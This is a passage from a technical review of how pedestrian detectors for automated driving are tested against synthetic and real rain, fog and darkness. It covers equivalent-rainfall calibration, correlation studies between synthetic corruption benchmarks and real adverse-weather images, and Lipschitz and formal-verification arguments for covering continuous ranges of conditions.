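| PAVIN | 175 | 139 |

At CARISSMA, the shortfall grew from 13% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest. An engineer who reported that a detector had passed at 50 mm per hour would have tested it at about 31 mm per hour. Giving rain intensity in a physical unit is useful only if someone measures the rain at the sensor.

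Even at the same intensity in millimetres per hour, artificial rain can affect a camera or lidar differently from natural rain, because its drops may be a different size. Suppose a sprinkler replaces each natural drop with eight drops of half the diameter. The volume of water is the same, but each small drop has a quarter of the original cross-section, so the eight together block twice as much light. Small drops also fall more slowly, so more of them are in the air at any moment.

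This helps to explain an odd result in earlier work that Xia and colleagues review. Montalban and colleagues pointed lidars at a target in artificial rain of 20 to 120 mm per hour. The number of points returned from the target fell at medium to high intensities, then partly recovered at 120 mm per hour. The researchers attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the size and distribution of the drops. Other experiments gave conflicting results on how rain generally affects lidar. In one, both the number of points and the strength of the echo fell steadily as rain increased, while in another the echo weakened but the number of points hardly changed.

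A detector that passes the most severe test may therefore still fail a milder one. Suppose the pedestrian detector uses lidar, and its engineers test it only at the facility's highest setting because they assume that lighter rain is easier. If that setting produces larger, sparser drops, the lidar may receive more points from a person than it would at a lower setting. The detector could then pass at 120 mm per hour and fail at 80. Digital corruptions such as frosted glass blur have the same problem. An engineer who wants to use one test as a bound on the others has to show that the detector performs worst on it, because a higher severity setting isn't enough evidence of that.

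### Equivalent rainfall

Xia and colleagues propose a way to describe artificial rain by the natural rain it most resembles. They measured an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long under three nozzles, with the facility set to "drizzle". A laser instrument recorded the size and speed of the falling drops at 45 points, arranged in five parallel paths of nine points each along the area's length. They estimated the values for a sixth path, between the fourth and fifth, by interpolation.

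For comparison, they had more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain, which they collected over a year in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou. The calculation for each path works as follows:

1. For each point, select natural samples of about the same intensity.
2. Compare the artificial and natural drops on a grid of 32 sizes by 32 speeds, and give the point a realism score. The score is lower if the point has drops of a size and speed that the natural samples lack.
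3. Average the intensities along the path, using the realism scores as weights.

If Rᵢ is the rainfall at point i and wᵢ is its realism score, the equivalent rainfall is:

R = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

For example, suppose three points on a path have rainfall of 6, 10 and 20 mm per hour and realism scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The plain average is 12 mm per hour, but the equivalent rainfall, which weights each point by its realism score, is 10.6 ÷ 1.2, or about 8.8 mm per hour. It is lower because the wettest point has the least realistic drops.

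They also calculate an uncertainty from how much the rainfall varies along the path. They widen it if the drops are unrealistic, and again if a lidar responds differently than in natural rain. For the lidar check, they placed a dummy 20 metres from the sensor and compared the number and strength of the returns from the dummy with those in RainSense, a dataset of 728 recordings in natural rain with the same kind of lidar and dummy.

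| Path | Plain average, mm per hour | Equivalent rainfall, mm per hour | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10.96 | 8.40 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.84 | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.18 | 13.03 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.31 | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.41 | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.86 | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

A single setting produced about 5 to 13 mm of rain per hour, depending on where in the lane the sensor travelled. Xia and colleagues recommend paths IV and VI, which have steady rainfall, fairly realistic drops and lidar readings close to those in natural rain.

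Path V shows most clearly that realistic drops do not guarantee realistic lidar returns. It had the most realistic drops, but the lidar received far more points from the dummy than in natural rain of that intensity. Someone who checked only the drops would have chosen the path on which a pedestrian is unusually easy for the lidar to detect.

The equivalent rainfall is an average of measured intensities, weighted by each point's realism score. If every point on a path had equally unrealistic drops, the weights would cancel and the result would be the plain average. The figure therefore means little without the realism score. The lidar readings also form part of the uncertainty, so they can't serve as independent confirmation that the method works, and Xia and colleagues don't use them that way. The natural samples stop at 20 mm per hour, so the method has no reference for a cloudburst.

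### Choosing the range of severities

A synthetic corruption that resembles the real condition at one severity is of little use if that severity never occurs in operation, or if worse ones do. This is easier to check when severity is expressed in physical units. For training with mixed densities, Mohamed and Huang used visibilities of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 300 metres. They reason that visibility above 300 metres means a mild haze that ordinary cameras can manage, but they report no measurement of that limit. For the pedestrian detector, engineers could look up how often visibility falls below 50 metres in the towns where the car will drive, and test at 500 metres to see whether mild haze is harmless.

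Another approach is to set the range by what people can still recognise, as Hu, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues proposed in 2022. Their principle is that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the system's either. Engineers could apply it to the pedestrian detector in four steps:

1. Make versions of each street scene at many severities, with and without pedestrians.
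2. Show each person only one version of a scene, so that nobody can remember a pedestrian from a clearer version.
3. Record the share of correct answers at each severity.
4. End the range where this share falls clearly below the share for clear images, and require the detector to perform well up to that point.

Suppose people answer correctly in 98% of clear images, 97% at a visibility of 100 metres, 95% at 60 metres and 70% at 40 metres. If the engineers accept a loss of up to three percentage points, the range ends at 60 metres. Lambertenghi and colleagues used a rougher version of this method, acting as the judges themselves. A larger group gives a more reliable limit, because two or three researchers who know the images may recognise more than other people.

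If most people can still find the pedestrian, the image must contain the information needed to do so, and a miss is the detector's failure. Setting the range this way also bases the limit on a measurement instead of a programmer's choice of settings.

The main objection is that human limits and a camera's limits differ. Someone looking at a photograph sees only what the camera recorded, so the experiment doesn't measure what a driver would see on the road. A detector can also fail long before a person does, as RT-DETR probably did in the mildest darkness of Vinaykumar and Kamasani's drone study. In the fog example, by contrast, the coat and wall at 80 metres differ by about 4 brightness levels, which a person might overlook but a detector with a low-noise camera might use. People have no sense comparable to lidar or radar, so asking them to recognise a pedestrian in a point cloud would mainly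 test their experience with such displays.

Human performance is therefore a sensible basis for a requirement on the detector, but a poor basis for coverage. In the example, the range stops at a visibility of 60 metres because people struggle in thicker fog, but the car may still drive into fog with a visibility of 40. Engineers should take the range of test severities from weather records and measurements on the road, then divide it at the human limit. Up to that limit, the detector has to find pedestrians. In thicker fog, engineers can test whether the car detects the fog and slows down or stops.

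## Whether results on synthetic corruptions predict results on real ones

A synthetic corruption that looks unrealistic can still be a useful test if premise 4 holds, meaning that the detectors that do well on it also do well in real bad weather. Researchers usually check this premise by scoring many trained models on both synthetic corruptions and real images, then calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores.

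Published studies disagree. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that robustness to synthetic changes predicted little about robustness to natural ones. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, concluded, with qualifications, that they are. The two teams used different models and different real images, and much of the disagreement arises because they also measured robustness differently.

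### Accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers in 213 conditions. They were concerned that a high score on unusual images may reflect general quality rather than robustness, because more accurate models tend to be more accurate everywhere. In their example, one classifier scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second scores higher on the shifted set, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5.

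Their remedy is a measure called effective robustness, which they calculate as follows:

1. Take the 78 standard models, which had only ordinary training on ImageNet.
2. Plot each model's accuracy on the shifted set against its clean accuracy, and fit a line. (They use a logit scale, which stretches the distances between accuracies near 0% and 100%.)
3. Read off β(x), the accuracy on the shifted set that the line predicts for a model with clean accuracy x.
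4. Subtract this prediction from the accuracy that a model f actually reaches:

ρ(f) = accuracy of f on the shifted set − β(clean accuracy of f)

If the line predicted 70% for the first classifier in the example and 82% for the second, their effective robustness would be +5 and −6 points.

A model with a positive value can still be the worse choice. Some classifiers in the study were trained against adversarial images, which lowered their clean accuracy. On one set of video frames, the ResNet-50 versions of these were on average 4.3 points above the line, but 8.5 points less accurate than the same network with ordinary training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the gain in accuracy over the same model without the special training.

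They then asked whether effective robustness to synthetic corruptions predicts effective robustness to seven natural shifts. Four are new image collections: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and single frames from two video datasets. Two more use the same videos but count a model as correct only if it is right on every similar frame nearby. The last is ImageNet-A. The table gives some of the correlations across the models that had special training or extra data. Cells with two figures cover the two video datasets.

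| Synthetic corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Single video frames | All nearby frames | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.65, 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56, 0.39 | 0.22, 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Defocus blur | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.65, 0.49 | 0.28, 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Snow | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.50, 0.43 | 0.60, 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04, −0.03 | −0.64, −0.60 | 0.04 |
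| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.65 | 0.03 |

The average over all corruptions, which most benchmarks report, barely predicts results on ObjectNet or ImageNet-A and only weakly predicts results on ImageNetV2. It predicts results on video better, perhaps because video frames often contain motion blur and compression artifacts, though Taori and colleagues leave the reason open.

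The negative correlations for fog probably come from one family of models. Networks trained against adversarial images are unusually consistent from frame to frame, but they do badly when contrast falls, as it does in fog. A study with fewer of these networks might not have found this relationship, so a published correlation depends partly on which models the researchers included.

How well results on a synthetic corruption predict results on real ones can also depend on how the corruption is programmed. The team had two versions of 18 of the 20 kinds of corruption, one from the published ImageNet-C files, which use JPEG compression, and one from their own faster code. Results on the published version of brightness have a correlation of 0.48 with results on ObjectNet, compared with 0.11 for the team's own version.

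Training on a synthetic corruption that predicts robustness to real shifts does not necessarily improve that robustness much. Brightness has the highest correlation with ImageNetV2 in the full table, at 0.56, but training a ResNet-50 on brightened images raised its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 only from −0.36 to −0.28 points.

These results are strong evidence against treating a corruption score as a measure of general robustness. They are weaker evidence about fog, rain, darkness and dirty lenses, because none of the seven collections was built to contain them. Taori and colleagues also say that their analysis does not rule out a particular synthetic shift predicting a particular natural one.

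### How better models can produce a correlation on their own

The correction for clean accuracy can change a verdict completely. Here are invented recall figures for five pedestrian detectors.

| Detector | Clean images | Synthetic fog | Real fog | Synthetic fog, compared with the trend | Real fog, compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 62% | 48% | +2 | −2 |
| B | 75% | 64% | 59% | −1 | +4 |
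| C | 80% | 68% | 60% | −2 | 0 |
| D | 85% | 74% | 61% | −1 | −4 |
| E | 90% | 82% | 72% | +2 | +2 |

Scores in synthetic and real fog have a correlation of 0.90, but mostly because both follow the clean scores. Each detector loses about 10 points in synthetic fog and about 20 in real fog. The last two columns show the scores with this trend removed, and the correlation between them is exactly zero. Despite the high original correlation, an engineer who already had the clean scores would learn nothing about real fog from the synthetic test.

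The raw scores correctly identify Detector E as the best in real fog, so someone who only wants to choose a detector can use them. However, the clean test would have picked the same one. The corrected correlation, unlike the raw one, shows whether the synthetic corruptions add anything to the clean test, which the engineers have already run.

### Synthetic blur and real blur

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) compared ten classifiers' error rates on 1,000 real blurry photographs with their mean error rates on the four synthetic blurs of ImageNet-C. The photographs came from Flickr searches that combined the names of ImageNet classes with the word "blurry". The table gives error rates, in per cent, for six of the ten classifiers, each a version of ResNet-50.

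| Training | Clean images | Synthetic blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| Against adversarial images | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |

Across all ten networks, the correlation between error rates on synthetic and real blur is about 0.88. General quality could explain the results of the adversarially trained network, which does poorly on every kind of image. It doesn't explain the results of the other nine, whose clean error rates all lie between 21.7% and 25.4% and have a correlation of only about 0.25 with their error rates on real blur. Without the adversarially trained network, the correlation between synthetic and real blur rises to about 0.94. The clearest example is DeepAugment with AugMix, which does slightly worse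 than ordinary training on clean images but clearly better on both kinds of blur.

This is good evidence that synthetic blur can rank classifiers for real blur, but the size of an improvement on synthetic blur is a poor guide to its size on real blur. The best training method cut the error rate by 20 percentage points on synthetic blur and by 7 on real blur. Across the nine similar networks, a fall of three points on synthetic blur went with a fall of about one point on real blur.

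The comparison also uses only 1,000 photographs, so an error rate of 55% is uncertain by about three points either way, and the order of models less than a point apart could easily change. People chose to upload and label these photographs, so the blur in them may differ from what a car camera produces on a rough road.

### Real fog, night, rain and snow

Agnihotri and colleagues made the comparison closest to driving. They tested SegFormer and other semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes recorded in ordinary weather in 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries.

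For the synthetic test, they applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to the Cityscapes validation images, all at severity 3, because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. For the real test, they used the fog, night, rain and snow images in ACDC (the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences), which show street scenes similar to those in Cityscapes. They scored each model by its mean intersection over union across object classes, then correlated the synthetic and real scores across models.

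The table gives their correlations. The last two columns are calculated from the correlation using standard formulas. The final column gives the probability that, of two models, the one with the better synthetic score also performs better in real conditions, where random guessing would give 50%. This calculation assumes that the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation | Share of variance accounted for | Chance of picking the better of two models |
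|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All | 0.759 | 58% | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% | 59% |

Agnihotri and colleagues' results don't support a conclusion as broad as the one they draw from the overall figure, that researchers can use synthetic corruptions instead of collecting images of real bad conditions. They write in their introduction that extensive real-world tests remain necessary if the correlation is weak, and it is weak for fog and night. They acknowledge that synthetic corruptions are not reliable for every type of corruption, and in a caption they limit the conclusion to "relative analysis", which means comparing models with each other.

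Comparing brightness with night is also strange. The brightness corruption in ImageNet-C makes an image lighter, so there was little reason to expect it to predict results in the dark. The low figure is a fair criticism of using ImageNet-C to cover night driving, but it isn't evidence about corruptions that simulate darkness. The paper reports no separate comparison for rain because the 15 corruptions don't include it.

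One synthetic corruption can look less realistic than another but better predict results on real images. Agnihotri and colleagues note that their synthetic snow looks different from real snow to a person, yet it has the highest correlation in the table. The vision-language judges used by Ruck and colleagues rejected most of the snow from rule-based programs and accepted much more of the fog. *CrowdCC* sets every severity of synthetic rain and snow so that selected image statistics fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of those in real photographs, but states that this does not check whether the rankings of models carry over to real weather.

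It is less certain that frost predicts real fog better than synthetic fog does. The list of models has 26 combinations of architecture and backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) for Cityscapes. Treated as independent, they give 95% intervals of about −0.04 to 0.65 for synthetic fog and 0.40 to 0.85 for frost, which overlap. The true uncertainty is greater because many of the models are larger and smaller versions of the same design. This evidence is too weak to justify replacing synthetic fog with frost, but it is a reason not to assume that a synthetic corruption predicts results on the real condition it is named after.

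None of these correlations is corrected for clean accuracy, so some of the agreement may come from models that are better in all conditions, or from differences between families of models. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same research group, found that segmentation models with transformer backbones withstand corruptions much better than those with older convolutional backbones. If transformers are also better in real weather, comparing the two families will produce a correlation even if the synthetic test can't show which of two transformers is more robust. A manufacturer choosing between two similar detectors needs to know the correlation within one family.

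One result suggests that general quality isn't the whole explanation. Moderate brightening usually does little harm, so a model's score on brightened images should be close to its clean score. If general quality were the whole explanation, that score would also predict results at night, but it hardly does. This is only a hint, but checking would be easy, because it requires no new images, only subtracting the trend with clean accuracy from the scores.

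The scores also average over all the classes. Fog is likely to reduce accuracy less on large, easy regions such as road and sky than on a distant person, so two models with the same mean score could differ greatly on pedestrians. A correlation between mean scores therefore doesn't establish a correlation between pedestrian scores, which matter most for the pedestrian detector.

### Real photographs under controlled light

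Light and camera settings are easier to control than weather. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed them, switching two ceiling lamps on and off and varying the camera's sensitivity (ISO), shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs in which the noise, blur and bad exposure come from a real lens and sensor.

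They trained a ResNet-50 further in several ways and compared its accuracy on ImageNet-C and on the new photographs. The advanced alterations were AugMix and DeepAugment, and the basic ones were simple colour changes.

| Further training | Clean images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping only | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With basic digital alterations | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
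| With basic and advanced digital alterations | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Cropping, resizing and flipping, half the images from ImageNet-ES | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |

The advanced alterations raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points and lowered it on the real photographs in ImageNet-ES by 1.3. The drop is small, and the test photographs show only 1,000 different pictures, so it is safer to conclude that the gain did not carry over than that the alterations made accuracy on real photographs worse. Training on real photographs raised accuracy by 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES but only 0.8 on ImageNet-C. In this experiment, improvement on either test was almost no evidence of improvement on the other.

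A second experiment shows how well clean accuracy alone predicts real results. Baek and colleagues tested 11 ready-made models, from a plain ResNet-50 to DINOv2, a much larger network trained on curated web images. The correlation between the models' clean accuracy and their accuracy on the real photographs at all manual settings is about 0.91. This is higher than the 0.759 for segmentation models, although the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison. A synthetic test whose correlation with real results is 0.8 or 0.9 is useful only if it predicts them better than clean accuracy does.

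Clean accuracy doesn't explain everything here either. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, DeepAugment and extra data scored only 0.7 points higher than the plain version on clean images but 11.2 points higher on the photographs. This seems to conflict with the first experiment, where the same two methods didn't help. The extra data may account for the difference, but the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the two methods.

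The plain ResNet-50 scored 86.3% on the original pictures and 80.1% on photographs taken with the best manual settings but, surprisingly, only 32.2% on photographs taken with the camera's automatic exposure. An engineer would normally treat automatic exposure as the undisturbed baseline and add corruptions to it. Part of the drop is probably specific to photographing a glowing screen in a dark room, which Baek and colleagues acknowledge is not the same as photographing real objects that reflect light.

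*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), by the same team, describes a successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, that addresses this limitation. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the new collection uses printed pictures instead of a screen and six lighting conditions instead of two, and its test set has 192,000 photographs, up from 64,000. Prints reflect the room's light as most objects do, but they are still flat, and neither collection contains rain or fog.

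### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whether scores are corrected for accuracy on clean images. Taori and colleagues made this correction and report a correlation of about 0.25 between scores on ImageNet-C-style corruptions and scores on ImageNetV2. Laugros and colleagues instead compared how much accuracy each classifier lost, and found a correlation of at least 0.857 between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2. The two studies used different classifiers, so the correction may not explain the whole gap. But clean accuracy predicts ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly for standard models, so removing its effect leaves little for corruption scores to predict.

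Whether synthetic results carry over also depends on the kind of real shift. Blur, noise and fog affect how the sensor records a scene, while a new viewpoint or country changes what is in it. We shouldn't expect training on noise to help a network recognise an unfamiliar kind of building. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this with photographs of shop fronts. A classifier trained on North American shops had an error rate of 27.2% on new images from the same region, 28.6% on images from an older camera and 56.7% on images from France. The error rate in France was 55.4% after training with AugMix and 59.1% after training with DeepAugment.

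A synthetic corruption is informative about a real condition when both damage the same features of the image, and this has to be measured for each pair. This is a better rule than saying that synthetic corruptions predict sensor degradations and nothing else, which two results contradict. DeepAugment with AugMix also cut the error rate on artistic renditions, such as paintings and toys, from 63.9% to 53.2%, although these are changes of content. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that such training makes networks rely less on fine texture, which would help with both blur and paintings. The same two methods didn't help with the real exposure changes in ImageNet-ES, which are sensor degradations.

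The tasks and models differ too. A classifier names one large object, a segmentation model labels every pixel, and a pedestrian detector has to find small, distant people. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* includes 61 object detectors but tests them only on synthetic images, so its claim that synthetic corruptions can stand in for real conditions is based on its segmentation models. The team behind the pedestrian detector can't assume that the figure of 0.759 applies to their system. They would need to run a group of similar detectors on synthetic and real fog and compare the results for people.

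### Ranking models and passing one

If the team did this and found a perfect correlation, they would know which detector is best but not whether any of them is good enough. The same is true when a fog test replaces a rain test. In the following invented example, a detector has to find at least 80% of pedestrians.

| Detector | Recall in synthetic fog | Passes? | Recall in real fog | Good enough? |
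|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | Yes | 81% | Yes |
| B | 88% | Yes | 75% | No |
| C | 84% | Yes | 69% | No |
| D | 78% | No | 60% | No |

The synthetic test ranks all four detectors correctly, and the points lie exactly on a straight line, so the correlation is 1. But detectors B and C pass the test and would still miss at least a quarter of the people in real fog. The correlation does not support the coverage claim, which is about this pass decision.

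With results in real fog for several detectors, the team can correct the pass mark. In this example, a recall of 80% in real fog corresponds on the fitted line to about 91% in synthetic fog, so the team should require at least 91% on the synthetic test. This correction needs the fitted line, which a paper that reports only the correlation doesn't provide.

Real results also scatter around the line. Suppose recall in real fog has a standard deviation of 8 points across detectors, and the correlation is 0.759. The scatter that remains after using the synthetic score is:

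8 × √(1 − 0.759²) = 5.2 points

A detector with a predicted recall of 80% could then plausibly have a true recall from about 70% to 90%. To be 95% sure that it reaches 80%, the team would need a prediction of about 89%. Agnihotri and colleagues found a correlation of 0.349 for fog, at which the synthetic test would reduce the scatter only from 8 points to 7.5.

Even this calculation assumes that the new detector resembles the ones used to fit the line. If only the new detector was trained on synthetic fog, it may perform far better on the test than on the road, as the gain of 20 points on synthetic blur and 7 on real blur suggests. The line should therefore be fitted to results that include detectors with the same kind of training.

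A correlation between synthetic and real results is most useful during development. A team with twenty candidate detectors can use synthetic fog to choose the few worth testing in real fog, provided that synthetic-fog scores predict real-fog results better than clean scores do. The team then needs to test the chosen detector on real images. If it finds 270 of 300 people in real fog, its recall is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 86% to 93%, and this estimate doesn't assume that a correlation seen in other models holds for this one. The interval is this narrow only if the 300 sightings are independent. Ten minutes of driving on one foggy morning can produce 300 images of people, but they may show the same dozen pedestrians in a single density of fog.

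## Whether finitely many tests can stand for a continuous range of conditions

Visibility in fog can be 60 metres, 61 metres or anything in between, but engineers can test only some of these values. Premise 5 is that results also hold between the tested points. A simple mathematical argument can support this premise, but the number of tests required grows very quickly.

### A grid of tests

Suppose engineers describe each condition by d parameters, such as fog density, darkness and dirt on the lens. They scale each parameter from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst level in the environment) and write s(x) for the pedestrian detector's score in condition x. The argument rests on the Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the score can change:

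|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y)

The distance here is the largest difference in any one parameter, and L is the steepest possible slope.

The engineers divide each parameter's range into ten equal steps and run one test at the centre of each resulting cell. Every condition is then within 0.05 of a test. If L is 2, the score can differ from the nearest test result by at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. A detector that finds at least 90% of people in every test therefore finds at least 80% in every condition in the range.

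In general, each parameter needs L ÷ (2 × tolerance) steps. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues use this formula in *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) for a single parameter, such as the angle of a rotated image. With d parameters, the number of steps has to be raised to the power d.

| Parameters | Tests if L = 2 | Tests if L = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 6 | 1 million | 10^12 |
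| 22 | 10^22 | 10^44 |

Shahbeigi and colleagues list 22 camera factors. At one test per second, 10^22 tests would take about 300 trillion years.

With L = 2 and three parameters, each test covers a cube with sides of 0.1, a thousandth of the whole range, so at least 1,000 tests are necessary however they are arranged. Pairwise testing needs just 18 tests for the same 22 factors, but only because it makes a much stronger assumption, that no failure needs more than two conditions together.

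The number of tests also depends on the definition of distance. If the condition uses straight-line distance, the corners of a cell are farther from its centre, so six parameters need 25 steps each, or about 244 million tests.

### What the grid argument assumes

Nobody knows L for a typical detector, and tests can only give a lower bound on it. For example, in Vinaykumar and Kamasani's drone study, RT-DETR's recall fell by 0.79 over the first 1.60 of 4.47 stops of darkness. If the full 4.47 stops are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that drop covers a distance of 0.36, so L is at least 2.2. If the whole drop happens within a tenth of that distance, L is at least 22.

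An upper limit on L has to come from the network's weights. One method is to work out the most each layer can amplify a change and multiply the results. Ten layers that can each triple a change give a limit of 59,049, which is too high to be useful and may be well above any amplification the network actually produces.

Recall doesn't strictly meet the Lipschitz condition either. Each person is found or missed, so recall on a fixed set of images changes in jumps. The condition suits the detector's confidence scores better. If the threshold is 0.50 and the tolerance is 0.1, the engineers would require a confidence of at least 0.60 for each person at every grid point.

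The parameters must also distinguish conditions that affect the system differently. If engineers describe rain only in millimetres per hour, two showers of equal intensity but different drop sizes share a point on the grid, although a lidar may respond to them differently. The argument then fails even if the grid is very fine.

The bound must also hold for new scenes, which is easier to achieve. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, gives the number of people the test images must contain. With about 2,000 independently sampled people, the engineers can be 95% sure that measured recall is no more than 5 points too high at any of 1,000 grid points. A million grid points need only about 3,400 people. The engineers can use the same people at every point because the corruptions are synthetic. To guarantee 80% recall, they would then require 95% in the tests, which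 leaves 10 points of margin for the gaps in the grid and 5 for the sampling of people. However, the sample must be random, and images from a few convenient streets are not.

### A detector that passes every test and still fails

There is also a general argument against relying on any finite list of tests:

1. Take a finite list of tests and a detector that passes them all.
2. Choose a condition outside the list, such as fog with a visibility of 63 metres, whose images differ from every test image.
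3. Build a copy of the detector that gives the same output on all other images but reports nobody on images from this condition.

The copy passes every test but fails to detect anyone 63 metres away. The original has the same test results, so they cannot show which of the two is in the car.

This proves that passing the tests never establishes coverage by itself. The engineers need another assumption, either about the model (its score doesn't change suddenly) or about the world (conditions outside the list are rare). The Lipschitz condition is an assumption about the model. It rules out the copy if some tests are close to 63 metres, because the copy's score drops faster than the condition allows.

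The argument doesn't prove that training would ever produce such a detector, since someone built the copy deliberately. Tests also still have value. The same argument applies to a bridge, which engineers also test under a limited number of loads. They accept those tests because they understand how steel behaves between the tested loads, but nobody has an equally reliable theory of how a learned detector behaves between two tested densities of fog.

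Tests that cover infinitely many conditions can still miss others. A method that checked every possible density of fog would leave out snow. Checking a continuous range can close the gaps between tests, but it doesn't cover conditions outside that range.

### Proving results over a range of transformations

Formal verification replaces separate tests with a calculation that applies to every setting in a range. For a classifier and a rotated image, it usually works as follows:

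1. Choose a range of angles, such as −10° to 10°.
2. Calculate lower and upper limits for the value of each pixel over that range.
3. Carry these limits through the network layer by layer, to obtain limits on the score of each class.
4. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no angle in the range can change the answer. The image is then certified.

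The limits can be wider than the true range but never narrower. A certificate therefore proves that an image is safe, but an image without one may still be safe.

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, improved the calculation of the pixel limits. They sample some angles, fit one straight line below the pixel's values and another above them, then move the lines apart to allow for any values between the samples. This step uses the Lipschitz condition, but L can be calculated here because the formula for rotating an image gives a limit on how fast each pixel can change. The verifier handles the network separately, using the network's weights.

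They took 100 images from each dataset and left out those the network misclassified even when unaltered. The table gives the share of the remaining images that they certified.

| Images | Neurons in the network | Range | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 9,618 | Rotation up to 30° | 87.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 9,618 | Rotation up to 5°, with small changes in size, contrast and brightness | 34.0% |
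| CIFAR-10 | 45,216 | Rotation up to 10° | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 312,000 | Rotation up to 2° | 91.1% |

The verifier proved a much smaller share of images safe when several changes were combined, even though each change was small. For one combination, it proved 34.0% of the images safe. Balunović and colleagues also tried 100 random alterations of each image for that combination and found no failures, so about two thirds of the images had neither a proof of safety nor a known failure. The verifier took almost nine minutes per image for the largest network in the table.

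Later methods are much faster. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, made verification fast enough to use during training and applied it to a driving network for the first time. Cohen and colleagues reduced the verification time for a digit rotated by up to 30° from 211 seconds to 0.4 seconds. Splitting this range into one-degree instead of six-degree pieces raised the share of all images certified from 86% to 98%. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs that is harder to classify, they certified only 18% of images for rotations up to 5°. Their method covers classifiers, and they name object detection as the next step.

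Rotation is a minor concern for most car cameras, but similar methods can cover other changes. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra et al., 2019) verifies robustness to changes such as brightness and contrast by writing the change as part of the network. The verifier then considers a range for one number, such as brightness, instead of a separate range for every pixel. Cohen and colleagues object that this approach often gives loose bounds for rotations and similar changes because it approximates each operation separately. *DeepCert* (2021) applies an existing verifier to blur, and *OccRob* (2023) covers images with a blocked region.

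The most relevant extension for a car may be to the position of the camera. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for how each pixel changes as the camera moves or turns. These formulas generally require a flat scene, such as a traffic sign, road marking or runway, because nearby objects would otherwise shift against the background. But if the camera turns without changing its position, they hold for any scene, including one with pedestrians. Engineers could therefore describe exactly how the image changes when a knock turns the camera by a few degrees, though they would still need a verifier that can handle their detector.

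Each of these certificates applies to a single image. A certificate for one photograph of a crossing covers every angle in the range but not a photograph of a different crossing, so the engineers still need a random sample of scenes.

### Every strength between clear and foggy

Fog and low sun are harder to verify because no simple formula turns a clear image into an accurate image of either. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, avoid the need for one by using a driving simulator. At each position on a road, they record a clear image and an image in the bad condition, then blend them:

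x(s) = clear image + s × (bad image − clear image), with s from 0 to 1

They apply this to small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. The verifier calculates how far the steering can move from its value on the clear image, averaged along the road. They divide the result by a tolerance, the steady steering error that would take the car out of its lane in 1.85 seconds, so a value above 1 is a failure. The table gives the results on an urban road for a network trained only on clear images.

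| Condition | Error at full strength | Largest error at any single strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01, at 41% strength |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87, at 60% strength |

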